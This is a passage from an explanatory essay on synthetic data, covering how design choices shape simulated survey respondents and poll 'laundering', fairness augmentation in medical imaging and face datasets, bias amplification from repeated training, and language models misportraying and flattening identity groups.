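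Someone has to clean the answers, because some models refuse to guess a person's race or sex and others return nonsense. A designer who also removes answers that look implausible is judging the personas against their own idea of the group. That idea can also determine when the work ends. A designer who rewrites the prompt whenever the results look odd, and stops when they look right, has built an expectation into the results even if the prompt never states it.

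### How far the choices move the result

Social scientists use the term analytic flexibility for this freedom to reach different results from the same material through defensible choices. Cummins measured it for simulated samples, beginning with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One was about whether people generally get what they deserve, and the other was about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

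Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or reasoning effort, the demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the questions came one at a time or together. The simulated correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest to the real correlation, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave zero. Setups that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to do worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

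The human correlation is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed by 0.26. By that standard, the simulations did about as well as another small group of people would have. But the setup that most often beat the human benchmark included no demographic information, so it could hardly have been imitating those particular people.

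Cummins also retested a well-known result that helped make simulated samples popular. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could reproduce how Americans' backgrounds, opinions and votes were related in a survey of the 2016 election. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns was 0.72. Cummins tried 66 setups on 500 of the survey's respondents, and among the 53 setups that gave usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. With a different reasonable setup, Argyle and colleagues could have reported that the simulation failed.

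A setup that closely matches some people's answers can fail on others. Cummins chose the setup that best matched half of the 85 people, and it reproduced their correlation to within 0.003. In the other half, the real correlation was 0.36 and the simulated one was −0.02. The same procedure worked much better on the 500 voters, where the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A check against real answers can therefore justify a simulation if there are enough answers and the designer has not already used them to choose the setup.

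Cummins recommends that researchers also publish a specification curve, which plots the result under every reasonable combination of choices. The curve would be the most direct evidence of how much a designer's choices determine the content.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 40 per cent of real wheelchair users favour a new layout for city buses, but the manufacturer doesn't know that. It generates 1,000 personas of wheelchair users and asks whether they would welcome a layout that "makes boarding quicker". Sixty-two per cent say yes. When it describes the layout instead as one that "lets you travel more independently", 81 per cent say yes.

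The usual standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in favour and n is the number of respondents. It is 1.5 percentage points for the 62 per cent and 1.2 for the 81 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals, which extend about two standard errors either way, run from 59 to 65 and from 79 to 83. Neither contains 40, and they don't overlap. With 100,000 personas, the first interval would narrow to between 61.7 and 62.3 and still exclude 40.

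The formula measures how much the figure would vary if the manufacturer drew more personas from the same generator with the same question. It doesn't measure the gap between the generator and actual wheelchair users, which is 22 points under one wording and 41 under the other. An estimate from five randomly chosen real wheelchair users would have a standard error of 22 points, so it would be about as informative as the thousand personas under the better wording.

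If the manufacturer now advertises that 81 per cent of wheelchair users want the layout, it is laundering. Its choice of wording moved the figure by 19 points, it credits the figure to wheelchair users, and none of them had a chance to contradict it. A small check would have been enough. Of twenty wheelchair users chosen at random, about eight would have favoured the layout, and the chance of finding sixteen or more is roughly 3 in 10,000. (A larger sample could also be used to correct the simulated figure, a method called rectification.)

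### Hard cases

Suppose instead that the personas had rejected the layout the manufacturer hoped to sell. That answer could still come from the manufacturer's choice of wording or model, just as easily as a welcome one could. If the manufacturer dropped the layout and announced that wheelchair users were against it, the company would still be presenting the results of its own choices as their views. The announcement would be right only by luck, since most of the real wheelchair users in the example don't favour the layout. The unexpected answer is useful if it prompts the manufacturer to go and ask them.

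Human panels can also present an organizer's opinions as other people's views. The phlogiston committee consisted of real professors, but the chair chose them for the answer she wanted. A manufacturer does much the same when it invites a dozen wheelchair users who have already praised its layout and reports their approval as what wheelchair users think, except that one of them may try the layout and change her mind.

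Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee will agree. She delegates the decision because she believes in departmental democracy. She isn't laundering it, because the committee was free to decide otherwise and she would have accepted the result. So consulting real people doesn't rule out laundering, but a predictable answer isn't enough to prove it.

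In March 2026 the news site Axios reported on a maternal-health survey that Aaru, one of Simile's competitors, had conducted for the organisation Heartland Forward. In it, 88 per cent of Americans supposedly saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. According to *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, by the poll collector 50+1, the release disclosed at the bottom that Aaru had questioned AI agents, but the Axios article looked like a report of any other poll. Axios later added an editor's note, which Tangermann quotes in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, describing Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

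Here one organisation made the choices, another paid for them, and a third attributed the result to the public. Axios should have read to the end of the release. But anyone who puts the percentages at the top of a release and the agents at the bottom can expect reporters to quote the percentages. Gallup has promised never to describe simulated results in language that implies direct human measurement. This works better than a footnote because the disclosure stays in the sentence that people copy.

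Mixing real people and AI agents in a sample makes it even harder to tell whose views a poll reflects. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 real people. The real answers could still affect the total, but if half of the people and all of the agents favoured a policy, the published figure would be 62 per cent.

### Does synthetic data close the debate?

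Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024), in *Generating reality and silencing debate*, make the broader argument that synthetic data discourages people from arguing about AI at all. Critics ask whom collected data leaves out and who agreed to supply it. Synthetic data seems to involve nobody, so people stop asking these questions. But the questions now concern how the data is designed rather than whom it represents, and powerful companies make those design choices in their laboratories.

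Their best example is a sketch of how a company might make training images for criminal investigations. The company would write a script for a stereotypical crime scene, based on statistics and the customer's suggestions, then film it and use a generator to multiply the footage. Idemia, which sells such systems, calls its synthetic images "completely fictional", but such a script would contain somebody's idea of what a crime looks like.

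In their short commentary, Helm and colleagues did not measure whether debate declines, and in polling, at least, it has not. Weatherby and Recht wrote in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the findings in the Axios story "were made up". Pew published its tests of synthetic samples, and 50+1 refuses to list synthetic polls. Simulation can even make assumptions easier to dispute. Cummins, for example, could change the choices one at a time and run the study 252 times, which would be too expensive with people.

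All this depends on critics knowing about the simulation and, for a test like Cummins's, being able to reproduce it. The first readers of the Axios article couldn't object to the simulation because they thought they were reading about a poll. Helm and colleagues are wrong if they mean that synthetic data always silences debate, but they are right about what happens when the data is no longer labeled as synthetic.

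The label is even easier to lose in training data, because no reader sees a percentage. Companies advertise synthetic data as "unbiased" because they can set the proportions of, say, different skin colours. They may then present a balanced count as proof that a system works for everyone, a practice known as diversity-washing. Buyers then have little reason to ask who decided what the added people should look like.

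## Synthetic members of under-represented groups in training data

In fairness augmentation, the designer decides which group needs more training examples and how many synthetic ones to add. The generator produces all the other details of those examples, using what it has learned from real members of the group and from other data. Developers like this approach because models tend to make more mistakes about groups with few training examples, and for a rare disease, more real examples can be nearly impossible to find.

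The designer first counts the real records in each combination of group and outcome, such as women over 80 who have COVID-19. The designer then chooses how many synthetic records to add to each combination, generates them, often discards the least convincing, and trains the model on the real and synthetic records together. A careful designer also tests the trained model on real records from each group.

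### From interpolation to diffusion models

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which dates from 2002, is one of the simplest generators. It remains popular because it takes little compute and needs no training. SMOTE picks a real record from the under-represented group, finds the records most similar to it, chooses one of these neighbours at random, and places a new record on the straight line between the two. For real records x and y, the new record is x + λ(y − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

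Suppose x is a 60-year-old patient with a blood lactate level of 2.0, and y is a 70-year-old with a level of 4.0. If λ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 and has a level of 2.6. If λ is 0.8, the patient is 68 and has a level of 3.6. No value of λ produces a 75-year-old, or a 62-year-old with a level of 3.9, although the hospital may well treat such people. Other pairs of records would fill some of these gaps, but SMOTE can never create a patient outside the range of the patients it started with.

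SMOTE's synthetic records also lie very close to real ones. In *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) measured how close synthetic patients with low blood pressure came to real ones. The smallest distance was 0.0023 for SMOTE and 52.6 for their own generator.

Their generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates records and the other classifies records as real or generated, which trains the first to produce more realistic ones. GANs can produce combinations that don't lie on a straight line between existing records, but they sometimes get stuck producing a narrow range of outputs, a failure called mode collapse.

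Most researchers now use diffusion models to make synthetic medical images. They add random noise to real images and train a network to remove it, guided by a written description of each image. The network can then start from pure noise and a new description, and remove the noise step by step to produce a new image. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, made chest scans in this way from prompts that gave a person's age and sex and whether the scan showed COVID-19. A designer can use such a model to generate 2,000 scans of women over 80 even if the hospital has only a handful, but whether the results look like scans of women over 80 depends on what the model learned from that handful and from any other data.

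### What the generator has to know

Augmentation should make a model work better for the people on whom someone will use it. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, state this as a formal condition. Let Q be the population on which someone will use the model, and let L_Q be a model's average error on that population. Augmentation succeeds only if

L_Q(augmented model) < L_Q(original model).

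Neither the balance of the training data nor the realism of the synthetic records appears in the condition.

Synthetic records can help only if the generator has relevant information about the population they are meant to represent. Designers often train the generator on the same data they want to improve, which Kulynych and colleagues call bootstrapped augmentation. Suppose a hospital has records of forty Black women over 70, all of whom came through its private clinic. A generator trained on the hospital's records can produce ten thousand more, but they will resemble private patients. Everything in the synthetic records comes from the forty women, the hospital's other patients, or assumptions built into the generator. Those assumptions may be right, but the hospital's data can't confirm them.

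Records that add no information about Q can still change a model's behaviour. Training minimises the average error over all records, so a large group influences the model more than a small one, and adding records for the small group increases its influence. Kulynych and colleagues accept that synthetic records can also reduce the effect of chance variation in a small sample. But a designer can get much of this benefit by repeating the small group's real records or giving them more weight. In the studies that Kulynych and colleagues cite, bootstrapped augmentation performed about as well as, or modestly better than, repeating records or using SMOTE. A fair test of a generator therefore compares it with these simpler methods as well as with no augmentation.

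A generator is more likely to help when it has information from outside the labelled training data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, an early success from Google, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on outside image collections. These included unlabelled images that showed what scans look like in the setting where the classifier would be used. The researchers could then generate images by diagnosis and demographic group to fill gaps in the labelled data. Classifiers trained on the mixture of real and synthetic images performed more evenly across groups and better at new clinical sites.

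A designer needs labelled examples from Q to find out whether augmentation has worked, but designers often use synthetic data because they have too few such examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. Testing on more of the hospital's original data doesn't solve the problem if the people in Q differ from the hospital's patients.

Testing takes fewer examples than training, which makes the problem less severe. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a designer might have hundreds of real examples, enough for a test, but not the thousands needed for training. If a model detects 80 per cent of the cases in some group, a test on 100 real cases will estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. With 20 cases the margin is about 18 points, so the test would miss all but the largest improvements. Augmentation is therefore easiest to justify for groups with too few real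 examples for training but enough for a reliable test.

### How many records to add, and where

A designer with a good generator still has to choose how many synthetic examples to add. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) offer a theory of how to choose in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. They measure unfairness by the Equal Opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of actual positive cases that a model detects. If a model detects 80 per cent of the sick men and 60 per cent of the sick women, the gap is 0.20.

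Ma and colleagues identify two ways unbalanced data can create a gap between groups. Positive cases may be rarer in one group, so the model predicts positives too rarely for cases like that group's. Or one group may be smaller, so a single rule for everyone fits the larger group better. In both situations, collecting more data in the same proportions will not close the gap.

The obvious remedy is full balancing, which brings every combination of group and outcome up to the size of the largest. In one of their simulations, group A has 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases, and group B has 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative. Full balancing adds 1,000 positive cases to A and 2,000 to B. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this shrinks the gap by at least

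G − C√ε,

where G grows with the imbalances that balancing removes, C is a constant and ε is the generator's error. For each combination, the error is the largest difference between the probability that the generator gives to any set of possible records and the true probability. The overall figure ε weights each combination by how much synthetic data it receives. In the simulation the weights are 1/12 for A's positive cases and 2/12 for B's. Errors about the smallest combination therefore count most, and the generator probably makes its largest errors there because it has the fewest real cases to learn from. The square root makes matters worse, since cutting ε to a quarter only halves the penalty.

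With a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic records would have the same effect as giving the real ones more weight. Any advantage over reweighting has to come from filling in sparse regions of a finite sample or from outside information. Ma and colleagues also propose an adaptive method. It starts with no synthetic data, tries adding to or subtracting from one combination at a time, and scores each attempt on real records held back from training. It makes the change that most reduces the gap, provided that accuracy stays within a set limit. Over 200 simulated runs, the averages were:

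| Method | Equal Opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.280 | 0.619 |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 |

SMOTE beat reweighting each time, but where to add examples or weight mattered more. Adaptive reweighting, which adds no synthetic people, left a smaller gap between groups than full balancing with SMOTE. Full balancing leaves a gap because one group's cases can still be harder to recognise when both groups have equal numbers.

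Ma and colleagues found similar results when they compared men with women in COMPAS, a real dataset about reoffending. The adaptive method reduced the gap further than full balancing did. When they also set a separate decision threshold for each sex, full balancing sometimes led to worse predictions than no augmentation.

The adaptive method still has the circular dependency, because it needs real validation records from every combination and its guarantee weakens as the smallest set of records shrinks. The theory also covers only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and it assumes that future cases will resemble the sample. The method suits a group that the data describe accurately but in small numbers, so it would not help the hospital whose records of older Black women came only from private patients.

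### Results with patient records

Marchesi and colleagues obtained one of the clearer favourable results. They predicted whether the last lactate reading of a patient with sepsis would be above a clinically important threshold, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. After they added enough synthetic Black patients to match the number of White ones, the AUC rose from 0.569 to 0.620 for Black patients and fell from 0.652 to 0.643 for White patients. The test patients were all real, and the generator had not been trained on them.

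The augmentation helped even though it was bootstrapped. The generator had also learned from White patients, so it could use relationships that hold for everyone, such as that between blood pressure and lactate. But Marchesi and colleagues compared the augmented data only with the original data in this test, and giving the real Black patients more weight might have worked just as well. An AUC of 0.620 is also poor for any patient.

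They also deliberately created a shortage by removing 80 per cent of the women's data and testing on other women. The typical error in predicting clinical measurements was 4.78 with the depleted data, 3.29 with the original data and 3.19 with synthetic data alone. This kind of experiment avoids the circular dependency because the researchers still have the records they removed. But deleting records usually leaves a smaller sample of the same sort of people, whereas a real shortage may leave out the poorest or the sickest.

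Callender, Boyd and colleagues (*SynthCraft*, 2026) got the opposite result with the AI assistant of the same name, which guides researchers through generating synthetic data. They took an American health survey of 2,924 people, about 4 per cent of whom had had a heart attack, and added synthetic records until every ethnic group was the same size. With all four generators they tried, the AUC for predicting heart attacks fell, both overall and within subgroups.

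The study was an unfavourable setting for augmentation. The model trained on real data already had an AUC of 0.818 and performed about equally well for each group, so there was little unfairness to remove. Callender and colleagues also tested the models on the original survey data that supplied the training records, which favours a model fitted to those records alone. The result is a good reason not to balance groups automatically, but it provides little evidence about groups for which a model performs poorly.

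Callender and colleagues also had the four generators produce whole synthetic populations. In the real survey, the odds of a heart attack among Black participants were 1.59 times those among Mexican Americans, after adjustment for age, weight and other factors. In the synthetic populations, the ratios were 0.56, 0.71, 1.37 and 5.27. Even the real figure is very uncertain, because few people in either group had had a heart attack. A researcher who saw only one of the synthetic populations could conclude that Black people were at much lower or much higher risk, depending on which one. One generator, designed to protect privacy, also cut the Black share of the population from 10 per cent to 3 and raised the White share from 61 per cent to 88.

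Such distortions are common enough that some researchers use augmentation to correct the generators themselves. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, trained three GANs on intensive-care records and compared the share of each combination of age, race and sex in the synthetic data with its share in the real data. Depending on the GAN, between 21 and 25 combinations had less than 80 per cent of their real share. They then added records to every combination with fewer than 150 real patients and retrained the GANs, which reduced the number below 80 per cent to between 12 and 16.

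The counts improved, but two of the three GANs could not generate records for a particular group on request. Salarian and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each small group, using fewer than 150 records from that group. They left it to later work to test whether a diagnostic model would work better for any of these patients.

### Results with X-rays

The best evidence in favour of fairness augmentation comes from chest X-rays. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 68,000 real X-rays from a Boston hospital. They combined each radiologist's report with both sexes and four racial or ethnic categories to generate 565,154 synthetic images. They then trained a disease classifier first on the synthetic images (pretraining) and then on real ones (fine-tuning).

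Moroianu and colleagues tested the classifier on more than 137,000 real images from five institutions. At all five, it had a higher AUC than a classifier trained only on real images. The AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.798 on new patients from the Boston hospital and from 0.661 to 0.726 on images from the US National Institutes of Health. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups in how often the classifier wrongly reported no disease shrank by 19 per cent on average. Mixing the synthetic and real images in a single stage of training was less effective and did not improve results on the Boston patients.

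The gains were less even by race. In Boston, AUC improved for seven of the eight combinations of sex and race, but not significantly for Asian women, and the gap between the best and worst combinations stayed at 0.149. On a Spanish dataset, the gap between combinations of age and sex widened from 0.295 to 0.315. Synthetic pretraining improved the classifier for nearly every group, which matters more to a patient than the gap does, but it did not reliably narrow the gap.

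The generator was trained on only 2,452 images of Asian patients and produced 97,903 synthetic ones. Moroianu and colleagues kept an image only if other models' predictions matched the requested age, sex and race. They gave up on 9.4 per cent of their prompts after repeated attempts, nearly always because the predicted race didn't match. This check removes obvious failures, but it may also remove X-rays of Asian patients that lack the features the checking model uses to classify race. None of the training methods they compared gave extra weight to real images from small groups, so this study also doesn't show whether adding synthetic images works better than reweighting.

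### The chest CT study

Ibrahim and colleagues report a much larger improvement for the worst-served group. They trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest CT images and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real training images had an MCC of 0.17 in the worst of ten groups defined by age and sex. They trained a second classifier first on 40,000 synthetic images, divided equally among the combinations of age, sex and diagnosis, and then on 585 real images, 1 per cent of the real training set. Its lowest score among the ten groups was 0.52, and its average was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the first classifier.

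Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold gain in data efficiency, and conclude that a hospital with a few hundred labelled images from minority patients could train a fair classifier. But they don't count the data used to train the generator, which was trained on 62,829 real images of 644 patients, all labelled by age, sex and diagnosis. That is more than the whole training set they were trying to do without. A hospital with a few hundred images could use the generator they released, but the results would depend on how closely its patients resembled those 644.

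Ibrahim and colleagues divided their data so that no patient appeared in more than one part. A more serious problem is that they trained the generator on the part they call "hold-out", which also appears to be the test set for the improvement from 0.17 to 0.52. If so, the second classifier learned from synthetic images modelled on the test patients, while the classifier trained only on real images did not. The study's other two real test sets also draw heavily on the generator's training data. It is unknown how much of the improvement would remain with new patients, and the effect could be largest in the rarest groups, where a few people determine the score.

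MCC is also unstable in small or lopsided groups. For example, a group might have 98 images that show COVID-19 and two that don't. A classifier that gets 97 of the 98 right has an MCC of 0.49 if it also gets one of the other two right, and −0.01 if it gets both wrong.

It is also unclear whether balancing the ages helped. Ibrahim and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict the age group shown in each synthetic image, and its predictions matched the prompts only 33 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among the five groups. For sex, they matched about 85 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes, but a set of images with equal numbers of prompts for each age group may still be far from equal in the ages it depicts.

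The study's unfavourable result is also weaker than it looks. When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed the 40,000 synthetic images with only 500 real ones in a single stage of training, the average MCC was 0.70 and the worst was 0.16. They say that the synthetic images harmed performance, but they compared this classifier with ones trained on far more real images. They reported no classifier trained on the 500 real images alone, so adding the synthetic images may have improved performance. Once the mixture contained about 20,000 real images, classifiers trained on it did better on average than those trained on all the real data without synthetic images.

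The comparison between the two training schedules is more trustworthy. With nearly the same data, training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards gave a worst score of 0.52, against 0.16 for mixing them. Both classifiers had the same improper help from the generator, so that help cannot easily explain the difference. Moroianu and colleagues also found that training on real images last worked better for patients their generator had never learned from. A likely reason is that 500 real images have little influence when mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones, but can correct a model's mistakes if they come last.

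### Synthetic people in the test set

When a group has few members in a dataset, it is hard to test a classifier on that group as well as to train on it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest using synthetic patients to audit classifiers for unfairness. They compared results from a reference set of 71,037 real images with those from a smaller set of 16,761 real images and from a synthetic set as large as the reference. When they ranked the seven groups they could compare by Matthews correlation coefficient, the synthetic set gave the same order as the reference (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the smaller real set had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference.

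The synthetic set did best where real images were scarce. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the smaller real set, the synthetic estimates of MCC were off by 0.081 on average and the real ones by 0.183. For larger groups, the synthetic estimates were off by 0.178 and the real ones by 0.070.

The reference overlaps with the generator's training data. To make the two real test sets, Ibrahim and colleagues pooled the 62,829 images that had trained the generator with 24,969 others, then divided the pool by patient. Even if all 24,969 others went into the reference, 65 per cent of its 71,037 images came from the generator's training data. If the others were spread across both sets in proportion to the sets' sizes, the share would be about 72 per cent. The generator had therefore already learned from most of the reference patients, while the smaller real set included none of them, so the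 generator unsurprisingly came closer to the reference.

Repeating the experiment with a separate reference could settle whether the method works for this generator. Ibrahim and colleagues advise anyone using a different generator to check it first against held-out real data. But a designer who has enough real members of a group to check the generator can test the classifier on those people directly. Synthetic patients are more useful for suggesting which groups to examine first, so that the designer can then find real patients in those groups.

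### Faces and diversity-washing

Medical researchers have diagnoses to test against, but developers of face recognition often lack a suitable collection of real faces. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) describe a dataset of synthetic faces that one of them built to evaluate face recognition systems. The software, from Synthesis AI, let its user set the age, race, sex, hair and pose of each face. The researcher first requested faces with race chosen at random. The results were evenly split by sex and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were White. The software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women, so it selected at random only from the groups it could generate.

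Whitney and Norman also examine FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 synthetic people. Its makers created them from scans of 511 real faces by varying the hair, expression and clothing. Thirty of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women or of Hispanic, Arab or Indian people of either sex. If the synthetic faces followed the proportions of the scans, nearly 6,000 would be Black men based on those 30 scans, almost 200 per scan.

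Changing the hair and clothing in an image of someone leaves their bone structure the same. If 6,000 synthetic faces are made this way from 30 randomly chosen Black men, and one Black man in fifty has a facial feature that causes errors in a recognition system, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 30 has the feature. It might then be missing from all 6,000 faces, and the system could pass a test on every one of them but still fail on men who have it. Whitney and Norman call this statistical diversity without representational diversity.

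They warn that such datasets invite diversity-washing, because the added faces answer a valid criticism of whom a dataset represents only superficially. This doesn't require bad faith, and the person who asked for random faces was trying to make the evaluation more representative. Diversity-washing also counts as laundering, in the sense defined earlier, if someone presents the faces as representing a group and never checks them against real members. (Whitney and Norman raise a separate objection, that synthetic faces let developers avoid asking for consent.)

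The number of synthetic people in a group is a poor measure of how well a dataset represents it. A buyer would learn more from the number of real people whose data was used to generate them, and from the error rate of a system trained on the dataset when it is tested on real members of the group. Moroianu and colleagues report both the number of real images for each race and the results on real patients, so readers can see that their method did little for Asian women in Boston.

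### Training on synthetic data again and again

Augmentation introduces a generator's errors once, but the errors can build up if the output is used to train the next generator. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a population and each generator reproduces only nine-tenths of the group's share in its training data. The group's share falls to 5.9 per cent after five rounds and 3.5 per cent after ten. If half of the training data in every round came from new real people, the group's share of that data would settle at about 9.1 per cent.

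Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot reported in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Kulynych and colleagues cite their work as a warning against using synthetic data where it doesn't suit the problem. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found a similar effect in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies. Differences between demographic groups widened with repeated training, most of all when each model learned from its own output.

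The differences also grew well before the usual signs of trouble appeared. Developers often monitor a language model by its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. In these experiments, perplexity could improve while the differences between groups increased, so a team that watched only perplexity would have thought training was going well. The experiments fed models far more of their own output than a careful developer would and used a single dataset, so they don't show how fast the effect would appear in a commercial model. Developers can check for the effect by testing each new version on the same real people, with separate results for each group.

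## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Simulated opinions are easier to check than synthetic patients, because archives hold real people's answers to thousands of old surveys. A researcher can put the same questions to a language model without showing it those answers, then compare its responses with the real ones. Teams that have done this disagree about how good the simulations are, partly because they build their simulated respondents differently and partly because they define a match differently.

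### How to build a simulated respondent

The simplest way to simulate a respondent is with a persona prompt that gives a few demographic facts. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) asked each model to answer a question as someone of a certain age, sex, country, education and social class. A designer can instead write a persona with a job, hobbies and a life story, although Li and colleagues found that the answers differ more from real ones as a model invents more of the story. A digital twin is prompted with one real person's interview transcript or answers to earlier surveys. Unlike these prompting methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on real survey answers.

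The designer also has to decide how to get an answer from the model. The prompt can ask for a single choice or for a probability for each option. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can calculate the probabilities directly.

### What counts as a match

If 100 people rate their trust in banks from 1 to 5, and half choose 1 and half choose 5, a simulation in which everyone chooses 3 has the right average but no spread. Another simulation might produce fifty 1s and fifty 5s but give the 5s to the people who really chose 1. It would have the right average and spread but the wrong answer for every person. If young people trust banks more than old people do, it would show the opposite.

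A claim that simulated answers are accurate may refer to the average, the spread, the differences between groups, the relations between answers, or each individual's answers. Only complete accuracy about individuals guarantees the rest. CVS could choose one reminder for all its patients using averages alone, but it would need the differences between groups to choose a different one for patients over 80.

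### The best results for simulation

Simulating survey respondents became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real Americans and had it predict their votes. Across three presidential elections, the predictions correlated with the actual votes at 0.90 to 0.94, according to the online review *AI-generated survey data*. The associations between pairs of answers were also close to the real ones, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a vote is one of the easier things to predict about an American because party allegiance usually determines it.

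Park and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed just over 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers, for example, an agent with that score would get 68 per cent right. The comparison is fair because no simulator can be expected to predict answers that people change at random, but readers who take the score to mean 85 correct answers in 100 will overrate the agents.

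It is less clear how much a model uses such personal material. Wang, Shan and Ku cite several studies, including Park's, in which people's interviews or earlier answers predicted their views better than demographic descriptions did. They also cite *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2026), in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only that person's demographics.

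Twins can also look accurate because the model's training data already contained similar results. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report four experiments by the survey company Verasight. One set of twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding twins unreliable. Still, pollsters publish Trump's approval rating constantly, and a model could reproduce it without simulating anybody.

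Fine-tuned models have had some success with group averages. Chen and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on survey data brought models' answers closer to each country's distribution, though the models still generalised poorly.

### Outsiders' accounts of a group

Researchers often ask respondents their age, race or sex because they expect answers to depend on these traits. A simulated respondent therefore has to answer as the people it represents do. A simulated blind person, for example, has to answer as blind people do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the usual way of training language models makes this harder.

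Online text rarely describes its author. A blind woman who writes about immigration may never mention that she is blind, so a model trained on her writing cannot connect her opinion with blind people. When the words "blind person" do appear, a sighted person may well have written them. A model prompted to answer as a blind person is therefore likely to draw on what sighted people write about blind people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this misportrayal. They also expect flattening, in which a model shows a group as more uniform than it is, because training rewards a model for giving high probability to the most likely text.

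They tested both predictions with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities, covering race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those that four models gave in July and August 2023. Two were small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each group and each model. The questions were open-ended and covered topics such as what life is like for the group in America, political issues, and whether a message was offensive.

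To detect misportrayal, the researchers measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of members or of imitators. Six measures, such as overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, gave 24 comparisons across the four models. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models were closer to the imitators in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people.

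In one answer about immigration, written from the perspective of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well write that. The result for White people probably has a different cause. White Americans seldom remark on their own race, so when a text mentions that someone is White, the writer is often not White.

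The pattern was consistent for only five of the 16 identities, and it disappeared when the task was to judge offensive messages or rewrite text more positively. Identity made little difference to answers in those tasks, so Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think substitution does less harm there than in questions about what it is like to belong to a group.

Flattening was much more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models often wrote that non-binary people suffer when others ignore their pronouns. Non-binary participants described more complicated situations, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

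### Three partial remedies

If the problem is that people rarely state their identity in what they write, a name may work better than a label, because names do appear beside their writing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre. This brought most models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, though not in every case, and helped less with White people. Names cannot help models simulate blind people, because a name does not reveal whether someone is blind.

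Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4 made its answers more random. At 1.4, its answers were as varied in wording as people's, but only because they had turned into nonsense. They were still less varied in meaning than people's answers.
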